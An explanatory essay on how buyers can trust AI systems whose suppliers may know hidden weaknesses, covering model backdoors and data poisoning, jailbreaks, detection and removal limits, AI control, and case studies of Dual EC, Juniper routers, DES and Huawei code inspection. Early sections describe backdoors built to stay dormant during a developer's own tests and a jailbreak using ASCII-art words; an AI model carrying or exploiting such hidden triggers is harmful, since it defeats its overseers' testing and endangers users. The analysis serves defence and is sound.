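# Trusting AI systems when the supplier may know their hidden weaknesses

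## What a supplier can know that a buyer cannot see

An organisation that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually knows less than its supplier about how the system can fail. Buyers of cars and medicines face a similar problem, but they can rely on inspectors who know what to look for. AI systems are harder to inspect because nobody wrote down their behaviour. A bank or ministry that buys a language model gets either a very large file of numbers or a connection to a computer that holds the file, and neither shows how the model will respond to an untried input.

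The supplier is whoever trains, builds, adapts or serves the system that the buyer relies on, and is often more than one company. A known weakness is a way to make the system fail that the supplier knows about, whether it planted the weakness or found it by chance. Who else can exploit the weakness matters a good deal. An exclusive weakness is one that only the holder of some secret can feasibly exploit. Critics suspected that Dual EC, a random number standard for use in encryption, had such a weakness. Many weaknesses of AI systems are not exclusive, and anyone who finds them can exploit them.

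### Learned systems and how they fail

Developers write the instructions in conventional software. For a modern AI model, they instead choose an architecture, which fixes the sequence of arithmetic operations but leaves millions or billions of numbers, called weights, adjustable. Training runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights to make it less wrong, and repeats. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that the model's behaviour then comes from patterns in the data, so someone who slips poisoned examples into the data can change that behaviour without leaving the kind of mark that an altered line of code leaves.

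Some weaknesses arise without ill will. One is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a learned model respond wrongly. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes researchers who fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs, and others who printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Attackers don't need to see inside the model, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to it.

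A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In one case NIST reports, a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the user drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

A backdoor, by contrast, is planted deliberately and gives its holder control that ordinary users lack. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger. In BadNets, the first published attack of this kind (2017), researchers stamped a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it mislabeled any later image with the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding model whose backdoor activates only when the input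 contains both signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name, so that it stays inactive when the model's own developer tests it.

A buyer who finds a strange failure may not be able to tell whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. NIST cites a result that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the attack.

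### How a supplier comes to know

A supplier that planted a backdoor knows what triggers it and what it does when triggered. This is the most complete knowledge a supplier can have of a hidden weakness, and the easiest to keep secret, since the supplier does not have to tell anyone else.

More often the supplier finds a weakness in testing and must decide what to do about it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes the head of a US intelligence agency facing the same choice after a staff member discovers a flaw in Windows 2000. Reporting the flaw would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its own successes, and its superiors would probably never learn of foreign operations that exploited the same flaw. A commercial supplier has different motives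 (lost sales, liability, the cost of a fix), but disclosure would also harm it immediately, while most of the harm from silence would fall on others.

Finally, a supplier can infer weaknesses from how it trained the model. It knows where the training data came from, which filters it applied and which shortcuts it took. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights). A supplier that trained on loosely filtered public text therefore has grounds to suspect a weakness that it has never observed. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet the smaller, private datasets used in later training stages less strictly than text from the open internet. Inference gives the supplier weaker knowledge than the other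 two kinds, and the supplier can avoid learning more by not investigating.

A buyer's access determines what they can learn about a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the architecture and weights. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data. A buyer who downloads a model's weights seldom gets that data, so they can examine the model closely and still lack what the supplier would need to infer a weakness.

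### Kinds of supplier

A buyer may distrust a supplier for several reasons. A malicious supplier plants a weakness to use or sell. A legally compelled supplier might prefer to do neither, but its government orders it to plant a weakness or hand over one it has found, and may forbid it to tell customers. A silent supplier has planted nothing but doesn't tell customers about the weaknesses it knows of.

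A compromised supplier has an intruder in its systems or a disloyal person on its staff. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attempt such an attack and insiders moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. If an executive is responsible, the distinction between a compromised supplier and a malicious one becomes less clear.

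A supplier may itself have been deceived. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists parties besides the original developer who could introduce a backdoor, including a firm that fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a special purpose), the author of an add-on, someone who compresses the weights to run on cheaper machines, the maintainer of a software package, and a compromised download service. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies of several other countries, tells organisations to identify subcontractors and distributors as well as the supplier they deal with. It also warns against inferring too much from a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the source published, but not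 whether someone changed it before publication.

These distinctions affect how far a buyer can rely on a supplier's assurances. A supplier that has been compromised or deceived can sincerely but wrongly deny that its model has a backdoor. Even when the denial is true, a supplier that doesn't disclose the weaknesses it knows about may still know of many jailbreaks.

### Thompson's compiler

This problem arose in computer security long before it arose in machine learning. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the printed version of his Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a program could contain a backdoor even though its source code was clean. His attack targeted the compiler, the program that translates the source code people read into the binary code machines run.

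Thompson built the argument in stages. A program can print its own source code and carry any amount of extra material. A compiler can also retain information that its source no longer contains. In Thompson's example, the programmer first writes in the compiler's source that the symbol for a vertical tab stands for character number 11, and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the compiled binary now supplies the meaning each time it compiles its successor.

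Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login command, it inserted code that accepted either the user's password or one he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the new binary. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and removed the alterations from the source. The login command stayed bugged "with no trace in source anywhere".

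Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier system. Attackers have since infected compilers, and the blog post *Ken Thompson – quotes – Reflections on Trust* (2016) points to cases involving Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015. It also links to a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The examiner compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the output bit for bit with the suspect binary. The two will differ if the suspect compiler has been adding code that is not in its source.

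The method requires the source code and compilation that gives the same result each time. Learned systems usually meet neither condition. The nearest thing to source code is the training data together with the training program, which the buyer rarely has. The buyer in Thompson's example could read the source code, although it gave no sign of the backdoor. NIST notes that the randomness in machine learning also makes it harder to borrow verification techniques from other fields.

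### Detecting, reconstructing, removing, containing

People who say they can "deal with" a backdoor may mean any of four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Detection methods try to determine whether a model has a backdoor. One approach in NIST's survey trains thousands of small models, some of them poisoned, and then trains a classifier to tell the poisoned models from the clean ones. The classifier gives a yes-or-no result but doesn't identify the trigger. Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) cautions that these detectors can miss a backdoor introduced during early training if it works through the model's normal mechanisms.

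Reconstruction means recovering the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Neural Cleanse, an early method, searches for a pattern that reliably pushes test images into the wrong class. It works best when the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place, and NIST expects it to have trouble with triggers that depend on meaning. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that hides the words of an input and measures how much each one controls the output. The method flags the input if the score exceeds a set threshold, and treats the highest-scoring word as the suspected trigger. This helps a buyer who already has an input containing the trigger, but it does not generate such an input, and finding one working trigger does not reveal the whole rule.

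*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested a method for removing backdoors that needs no knowledge of the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) classes it among methods that neutralise a backdoor by further training. After the method was applied, the attack still worked an average of 5.9% of the time on one model, 4.4% on another and 2.9% on a third, across triggers of a word, a sentence and a paragraph. Even at 2.9%, an attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of succeeding within about two dozen tries, if the tries are independent.

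The last task is to limit the harm if the backdoor fires. Matsuoka points out that even a perfectly backdoored model cannot send a secret over a network connection it does not have, or delete a file it can only read. Banerjee and Aarne describe a version of this called "AI control", which focuses on monitoring the model and blocking bad actions because certainty about the model may never be possible. Limiting harm is the only one of the four tasks that needs no insight into the model. But it makes the model somewhat less useful, and it helps least when the answer itself does the damage, such as a slanted intelligence assessment that somebody believes.

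### What clean tests prove

Most buyers start by testing, and we can calculate how much they learn from it. Suppose a buyer with black-box access thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains a backdoor. If it does, the trigger appears in one test input per million, and the buyer always recognises the bad output. The buyer runs 100,000 independent tests, and all of them come back clean.

A backdoored model passes a single test with probability 0.999999. It passes all 100,000 with probability 0.999999^100,000, which is about 0.905, so the tests miss the backdoor about 90% of the time. A model without a backdoor always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new suspicion:

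(0.05 × 0.905) / (0.05 × 0.905 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.045

After 100,000 clean tests, the buyer's suspicion has fallen only from 5% to about 4.5%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 1.65 million clean tests, and three million lower it to roughly 0.26%. These figures generously assume that the tester recognizes every bad output, even though subtly insecure code looks a lot like ordinary code. If the tester misses half of the bad outputs, 100,000 clean tests leave the suspicion at nearly 4.8%.

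Now suppose the trigger is a secret string of 128 random bits, one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. A tester who had tried a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have had around a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it, so for practical purposes the suspicion stays at 5% after testing. White-box access may not help the buyer either, since cryptographers have described backdoors that are provably undetectable by inspection under stated assumptions.

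Random testing is still useful. A fault that shows up once in a thousand inputs will almost certainly appear in 100,000 tests, and faults like that do most of the everyday damage. But random testing cannot settle whether a system fails on rare, chosen inputs. On that question, the buyer's conclusion depends mostly on its initial 5% estimate, which has to come from other evidence, such as the supplier's record, the laws the supplier is subject to, and who handled the files.

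Weaknesses that nobody planted pose a related problem, because the attacker needs only one. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds 10,000 of them, which gives only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, but his own rates yield the smaller numbers, and they make his point more strongly.)

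### The market for lemons

If buyers cannot tell a sound product from an unsound one, they will not pay extra for the sound one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can stop all trade, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so buyers value a typical car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, and will not pay p. Lowering the price does not help, because owners then withdraw the best remaining cars, and in the end nothing sells.

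Anderson applied the argument to security products, and it also applies fairly well to AI. A supplier that spends heavily on finding and fixing weaknesses has higher costs than one that does not, but buyers cannot tell their models apart. Anderson and Moore likewise observe in a survey of security economics that software developers get no reward for stronger code because most users cannot recognise it.

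*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 blog post, disputes that security fits Akerlof's lemons model, because the model requires a seller who knows the product's quality, and sellers of security know as little as their customers. This is partly right for AI, since no supplier knows every jailbreak that works on its system. But a supplier that planted a backdoor or has unpublished test results does know something about quality that the buyer does not. Akerlof's argument therefore applies to weaknesses the supplier knows about. It does not apply to unknown ones, where the buyer is no better off even though the supplier is hiding nothing.

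Akerlof also listed institutions that counter the problem: guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate; and licensing. Guarantees and brand names work only when failures are discovered, and a backdoor that fires once, against one victim, may never be traced to the model. That leaves certification by somebody who can look more closely than the buyer can, and how well it works depends a lot on who pays. Anderson writes that under the Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself. Under the European counterpart, the vendor paid, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement, which gave vendors a reason to shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson and Moore report that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure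 than products picked at random.

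## Dual EC: a random number standard with a possible secret key

Encryption protects a message only if an eavesdropper cannot guess the secret key, and computers make their keys from random numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of producing such numbers. One of them was Dual EC, and whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that makes its output predictable. Those constants came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

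### How the generator works

Physical processes inside a computer supply true randomness, but slowly. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that uses a little of it to produce a long run of numbers that look random. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. When a program asks for output, the generator computes a new state from the old one, then the output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same procedure and predict all later outputs, so it must be infeasible to work back from an output to the state. This matters because programs make some outputs public. For instance, a web server sends random values unencrypted when it opens an encrypted connection, and a moment later it may draw a secret key from the same generator.

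Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Here, a curve is a set of points (x, y) whose whole-number coordinates satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at twelve. A rule for adding points turns any two points on the curve into a third. Adding s copies of a point Q together gives the point sQ, which a computer can calculate quickly even when s is enormous. Finding s from Q and sQ is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a feasible way to solve it on a well-chosen curve.

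The standard names a curve, P-256, and two points on it, P and Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the procedure. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R. From a starting state s₀, the generator computes:

- new state: s₁ = x(s₀P)
- raw output: r₁ = x(s₁Q)
- next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)

The raw output is 32 bytes long. The generator drops the first two bytes (16 bits) and releases the other 30.

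Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. From the output they recover the point s₁Q, and they multiply it by d:

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is the next state. They never learn s₁, and they do not need it.

The two missing bytes barely slow the attacker, who can try all 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible values. About half of these are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves about 2¹⁵ candidates, according to *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, the 2007 slides by Shumow and Ferguson that made the attack widely known. The attacker then uses each candidate to predict the next two bytes of output and discards those that give the wrong bytes. In every experiment Shumow and Ferguson ran, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

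The attack is easy to follow on a tiny curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with arithmetic that wraps around at 17. Let Q = (5, 1) and d = 7, so that P = 7Q = (0, 6), and let the state be 4. Then 4Q = (3, 1), so the generator outputs 3. Its next state comes from 4P = (7, 6), and is therefore 7. An attacker who sees the 3 finds the point (3, 1), multiplies it by 7, gets (7, 6) and knows the next state. (The curve also has a point (3, 16), which leads to the same answer.)

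On a curve this small, an outsider can find d by listing all 18 multiples of Q. P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ multiples, and the best publicly known methods for finding d take around 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

### "Nobody but us"

Only a holder of d can therefore exploit Dual EC's weakness, although everyone can read P, Q and some of the output. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues note in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that anyone else would need a method that broke elliptic curve cryptography in general. The NSA's jargon for this kind of arrangement is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", meaning that the agency can read the data but it is secure against everyone else.

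The agency had tried to get such an arrangement openly. In 1993 it introduced Clipper, an encryption chip that let the US government recover the user's keys. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, report that NIST received 320 public comments on the proposal, two of them favourable, and approved it anyway. A few years later the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung named the covert version kleptography. In kleptography, the maker of a cryptographic product builds in a leak that only the maker can read, while the output looks normal to everyone else. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks.

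The standard does not show whether anyone knows d. The number of points on P-256 is prime, so for any two points P and Q (leaving aside the curve's zero point) there is some d with P = dQ. An honest designer who picked Q at random and a dishonest one who calculated it from a secret number could publish the same document. A buyer cannot tell which designer wrote it by examining the constants, or by testing the output, because the generator runs identically in both cases. The buyer would have to find out how the designer chose Q.

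### From the first warnings to withdrawal

Dual EC reached NIST through two other standards bodies, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Kostyuk and Landau consider this a clever move by the NSA, since ANSI charges fees that few universities pay and ISO admits only national standards bodies. Academic cryptographers, who were the most likely to object, were mostly absent. In 2003 the US delegation rejected ISO's entire draft on random numbers and offered a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with the same P and Q. ISO published its version in 2005.

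John Kelsey, one of the NIST standard's two named authors, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. The attack requires that private key. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q in a different, standard way, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had missed the significance.

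Others had understood the problem by then. In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the attack in a patent application that covered ways to exploit it and to prevent it. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST issued its standard, but attracted almost no attention until December 2013. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack to ANSI in 2005.

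The first academic objections concerned a different flaw. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his result. Finding the bias required no secret key, unlike using the suspected backdoor. The obvious fix was to release far fewer bits at each step. This would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess, but NIST did not change the output length.

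NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own P and Q. But it advised against doing so, "to avoid using potentially weak points", and certified products for government use only if they kept the published points. The 2006 version of the algorithm let programs mix fresh input into the state, which often prevented the attack when an attacker saw no more than 30 bytes at a time. In March 2007, NIST added a step that made the attack work again. Its stated purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this without helping the attacker.

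Dan Shumow and Ferguson gave their short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret number d. NIST kept the algorithm and wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had urged people not to use Dual EC, that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. That was true, but someone who held d would have left no evidence of it unless they chose to.

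Most cryptographers assumed that no one would use Dual EC after the criticism. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard internationally. People then discovered that dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and that RSA Security's BSAFE library used it by default. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, records that RSA warned developers against its own default that month. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the preferred generator.

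In September 2013, NIST told the public to stop using Dual EC. It removed Dual EC from the draft guidance in April 2014, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final revision, which omits it.

### What is proved, reported and unknown

The mathematics proves that a backdoor was possible, and experiments prove that it would have worked against real software. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers did not have d for the standard's points, so they swapped in points for which they had chosen d and attacked TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the generator's state from one version of BSAFE in about two seconds and from another in about an hour. Microsoft's library took up to three hours when they had only a single connection. The attack also works on traffic recorded years earlier.

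The fourth library in the study, a government-certified version of OpenSSL, had a bug that made its self-test fail whenever a user switched Dual EC on. Nobody had probably ever used Dual EC in it, and the certification had not caught the bug.

The claim that the NSA planted the backdoor comes from news reporting. Kostyuk and Landau treat it as established, but the *New York Times* wrote only that classified memos "appear to confirm" it. Other events are consistent with the claim. The NSA discouraged the safe way of choosing Q, and one of its employees later co-wrote a proposal, Extended Random, for TLS connections to reveal more random bytes. The proposal would have cut the work of a typical attack from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵, and its stated justification, "cryptographic parity", is not a term cryptographers commonly use. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, another of Green's posts,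 warns that absolute proof is rare in such cases and that investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences.

Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to substitute any parameters they liked. This innocent explanation explains why the NSA wanted its own points in the standard, but not why it stopped Johnson from discussing another way to generate Q. George also said that nobody had taken up his challenge to critics to generate their own parameters and carry out the attack, but the researchers had posted their TLS results the month before.

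Outsiders don't know who, if anyone, holds d or has used it to read traffic. The NSA told the ANSI committee only that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Most likely, the weakness was planted deliberately. But the possibility alone was reason enough for a buyer in 2007 to use a different generator.

### The intruder who changed Juniper's lock

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers. Customers used these routers to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links across the public internet. Juniper appeared to have taken two precautions. It replaced the standard's Q with its own, and it said that Dual EC only supplied input to an older generator, X9.31, whose output the routers used.

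The second precaution never worked. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that, each time the router needed a random number, it first ran Dual EC to refill X9.31. This step left 32 bytes of Dual EC output in a shared area of memory and set a shared counter to 32. X9.31 was then supposed to overwrite those bytes in a loop that ran only while the counter was below 32, so the loop never ran and the router used the raw Dual EC output. The laboratory that certified the product missed the bug, as did several experienced researchers who already suspected there was one in this routine.

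Juniper introduced this code in October 2008, together with other changes that made an attack easier. Earlier versions of ScreenOS began a VPN connection by sending a 20-byte random value. An attacker who saw only 20 of a Dual EC point's 32 bytes would have had 2⁹⁶ possibilities to try, too many to be feasible. The new version sent 32 bytes, 30 of them from a single point, which left only 2¹⁶ possibilities. It also tended to generate these public values before the secret ones, so an attacker could often break a connection from a recording of that connection alone. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this on a router they had bought, by installing a Q for which they knew d and decrypting three kinds of VPN connection. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers had made the 2008 changes.

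We also don't know whether anyone knew the d that matched Juniper's Q, because the company has never explained how it generated the point. In 2012, an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, which required changing only the constant and the expected answer in a self-test. Juniper distributed the intruder's constant to its customers in official releases from September 2012 until December 2015. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS was not vulnerable because it used Juniper's own points, although ScreenOS was by then using the intruder's Q.

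No customer could have noticed the switch by testing, because the output looked as random as before. Juniper found the change in a code review in December 2015. It first restored its old Q, and promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Kostyuk and Landau cite a 2021 Bloomberg report that the intruders had links to the Chinese government and that Juniper had adopted Dual EC at the US Defense Department's request.

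"Nobody but us" assumes that the owner can keep the key secret. The Juniper intruder didn't need to steal a key, and instead replaced the constant in the software that determined which key would work. This also shut out whoever had held the old key, if anyone had. Putting a complete backdoor into clean software would have taken many conspicuous changes, but Juniper's engineers had already made them. Only someone with the current key could exploit the weakness at any time, but this did not make customers safer.

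### The constants that made DES stronger

Unexplained constants from a secretive agency are sometimes harmless. In the 1970s the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from IBM that the NSA had evaluated. Its core was a set of eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaced six bits with four. IBM and the NSA did not publish their rules for choosing the tables, and critics suspected a backdoor.

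Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack on ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences pass through the cipher's tables more often than they would by chance, the pattern reveals bits of the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and replacing its tables, called S-boxes, with random ones made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of the IBM team explained that the designers had known of the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the method.

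The designers thus knew something about the cipher that buyers did not, and used it to the buyers' benefit. The NSA also weakened DES, but in a way that everyone could see. Kostyuk and Landau cite an internal history in which the agency confirmed that it had pressed for a 56-bit key when IBM wanted 64 bits. Each bit doubles the number of keys, so the longer key would have taken 256 times as long to find by trying every possibility. In 1997 thousands of computers linked over the internet found a DES key in 96 days. The next year a $250,000 machine did it in 56 hours. At that speed, finding a 64-bit key would have taken around 20 months. Anyone could work out the danger of a short key, and anyone with enough money could exploit it, including America's adversaries. Critics had to guess about the tables, and guessed wrong, but they had openly objected to the key length from the start.

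### What a buyer could have done

The simplest defence against Dual EC was to choose another generator. NIST's standard offered three others, built on hash functions (which scramble data into a fixed-length number) or on a block cipher. None used a pair of points with a hidden relation, and all ran far faster. But many buyers never knew they had a choice, because Dual EC was the default in a software library inside the product they bought. To find out, they would have had to ask their supplier which generator the product used.

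A buyer could also have generated a new Q itself. It would not matter whether the buyer then knew d, since the secret would be its own. Shumow and Ferguson suggested a fresh random Q for every copy of the generator. But US agencies that needed certified products had to accept the published points, and in most commercial libraries only the vendor could easily change them. The researchers who attacked TLS had to reverse-engineer three of the four libraries they studied. In December 2013, Kelsey said in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used the option to generate verifiably random points. Juniper's customers did get a new Q, but Juniper had chosen it, so they had to trust Juniper instead of the NSA.

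The remaining option was to demand constants with a verifiable origin, which cryptographers call "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. For example, the designer can use the digits of pi or apply a hash function to a published phrase, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Certicom's patent application describes doing this for Dual EC by hashing a published string and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. The application adds that P must also be verifiable or already fixed. Otherwise, a designer could take a verifiable Q, pick a secret d, and publish dQ as P.

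Such numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designer still chooses the phrase, the hash function and the way of turning the result into a constant. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, examined an attacker who knows of a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants the public to accept one of them. The difficulty depends on which choices the public will accept as innocent. Suppose that one curve in a million has the weakness, and that the designer faces 20 decisions with two equally natural options each. The designer can privately generate all of the roughly one million possible curves and has about a 65% chance of finding at least one weak curve among them. If there is one, the designer can publish it with a tidy justification for each decision.

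The same trick would fail against Dual EC if P were already fixed, because the designer would need the hash to land on a point for which it already knew d. With a table of 2⁶⁰ such points, around a billion billion, and as many attempts at the phrase, the chance of a match would be about 2⁶⁰ × 2⁶⁰ / 2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻¹³⁶. Verifiable constants are therefore a very good defence against a backdoor that needs a specific secret number, but a poor one against a weakness common enough to find by searching. They would also have been the wrong requirement for DES, because its designers made its tables strong by choosing them deliberately.

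### How NIST recovered

Buyers seldom check a standard's constants themselves, so it mattered a great deal whether cryptographers would trust NIST again. Kostyuk and Landau trace NIST's error to asking whether someone had corrupted Dual EC, and finding no evidence of it, when it should have asked whether someone could have. Kelsey (2015) pointed to NIST's dependence on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, a closed editing committee that played down outside criticism, a champion for Dual EC on that committee, and poor records.

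NIST brought in outside reviewers and changed its rules. It now accepts submissions to its standards only in writing, and names any agency that helps design a standard. It had four cryptographers on staff when it approved Dual EC, and more than three times as many by 2019. It also returned to a method that had worked well when it chose the successor to DES. It had invited designs from around the world, let researchers attack them in public, and picked one by two Belgians. When NIST called for new algorithms to resist quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries.

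That response is good evidence that cryptographers were willing to work with NIST, but weaker evidence that they trusted it. Bernstein still suspected a private channel to the NSA, and other participants also had doubts. One cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that the value of NIST's standards came from the many outsiders who evaluate the candidates, and that an algorithm NIST chooses is used worldwide. Kostyuk and Landau also found that, as of 2022, no other organisation could take NIST's place.

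## Huawei equipment in Britain: inspecting a supplier's code

Unlike Juniper's customers, who could not read the code in their routers, the British government negotiated access to the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, security-cleared engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, read the code and tested Huawei's products. In 2018 alone they reported several hundred flaws and other problems. British officials did not think the Chinese state was responsible for them, but in a decade of inspection the engineers never established that the equipment had no backdoor.

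### A laboratory that the supplier owned

The engineers worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned the centre, agreed its budget each year and provided its posts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, dealt with HCSEC for the government and sponsored the staff's security clearances.

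The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). All needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. Three people already working there failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, as did one more in 2018.

The Oversight Board had supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included civil servants and representatives of the operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, although GCHQ had the final say in a dispute. The members agreed the reports from 2018 to 2021 unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticisms in them.

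Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and they raised no major concern in any of those four reports. They did not assess the quality of the technical work, and they did find some lapses. In 2019, Huawei received three reports of minor flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. The centre's director controlled its money and staff under a letter of authority from Huawei, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the letter expired in December 2020 before Huawei had issued a new one. A contractual problem that year also limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The centre seems to have been independent in practice, but this partly depended on Huawei's cooperation.

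The centre usually reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected its networks. It did this in 2019, so for a while the buyer knew more about a weakness than the supplier did.

### Matching the source code to the installed program

The inspectors read source code, but a phone mast runs the compiled binary. If Huawei had built its products from different source code, reading the code in Banbury would have revealed little about them. A reproducible build lets inspectors check whether the shipped binary came from the code they read. They build the program again from that code, using the same tools and settings as the supplier, and compare the result with the shipped binary.

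This works only if the same inputs always produce the same output. Some compilers, however, write the date into the file, and some of Huawei's tools optimised a program differently depending on the settings of the machine they ran on. The NCSC therefore asked for "binary equivalence", which allows differences between the two files if they are easy to explain.

The Board pointed out that even a perfect match does not show whether the code is secure or well written. A match also would not expose a compiler altered in the way Thompson described if the inspector rebuilt the program with that same compiler.

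The centre first attempted binary equivalence in 2011, but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code, which it delivered during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had been working from incomplete source code for about seven years. The Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, but a buyer that negotiates access to a supplier's code should check early that it has received all of it.

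Huawei and the centre then tried to make four products rebuildable. They had succeeded with one by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), which set an expectation that every product would follow by mid-2020. But no operator could install the rebuilt version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have.

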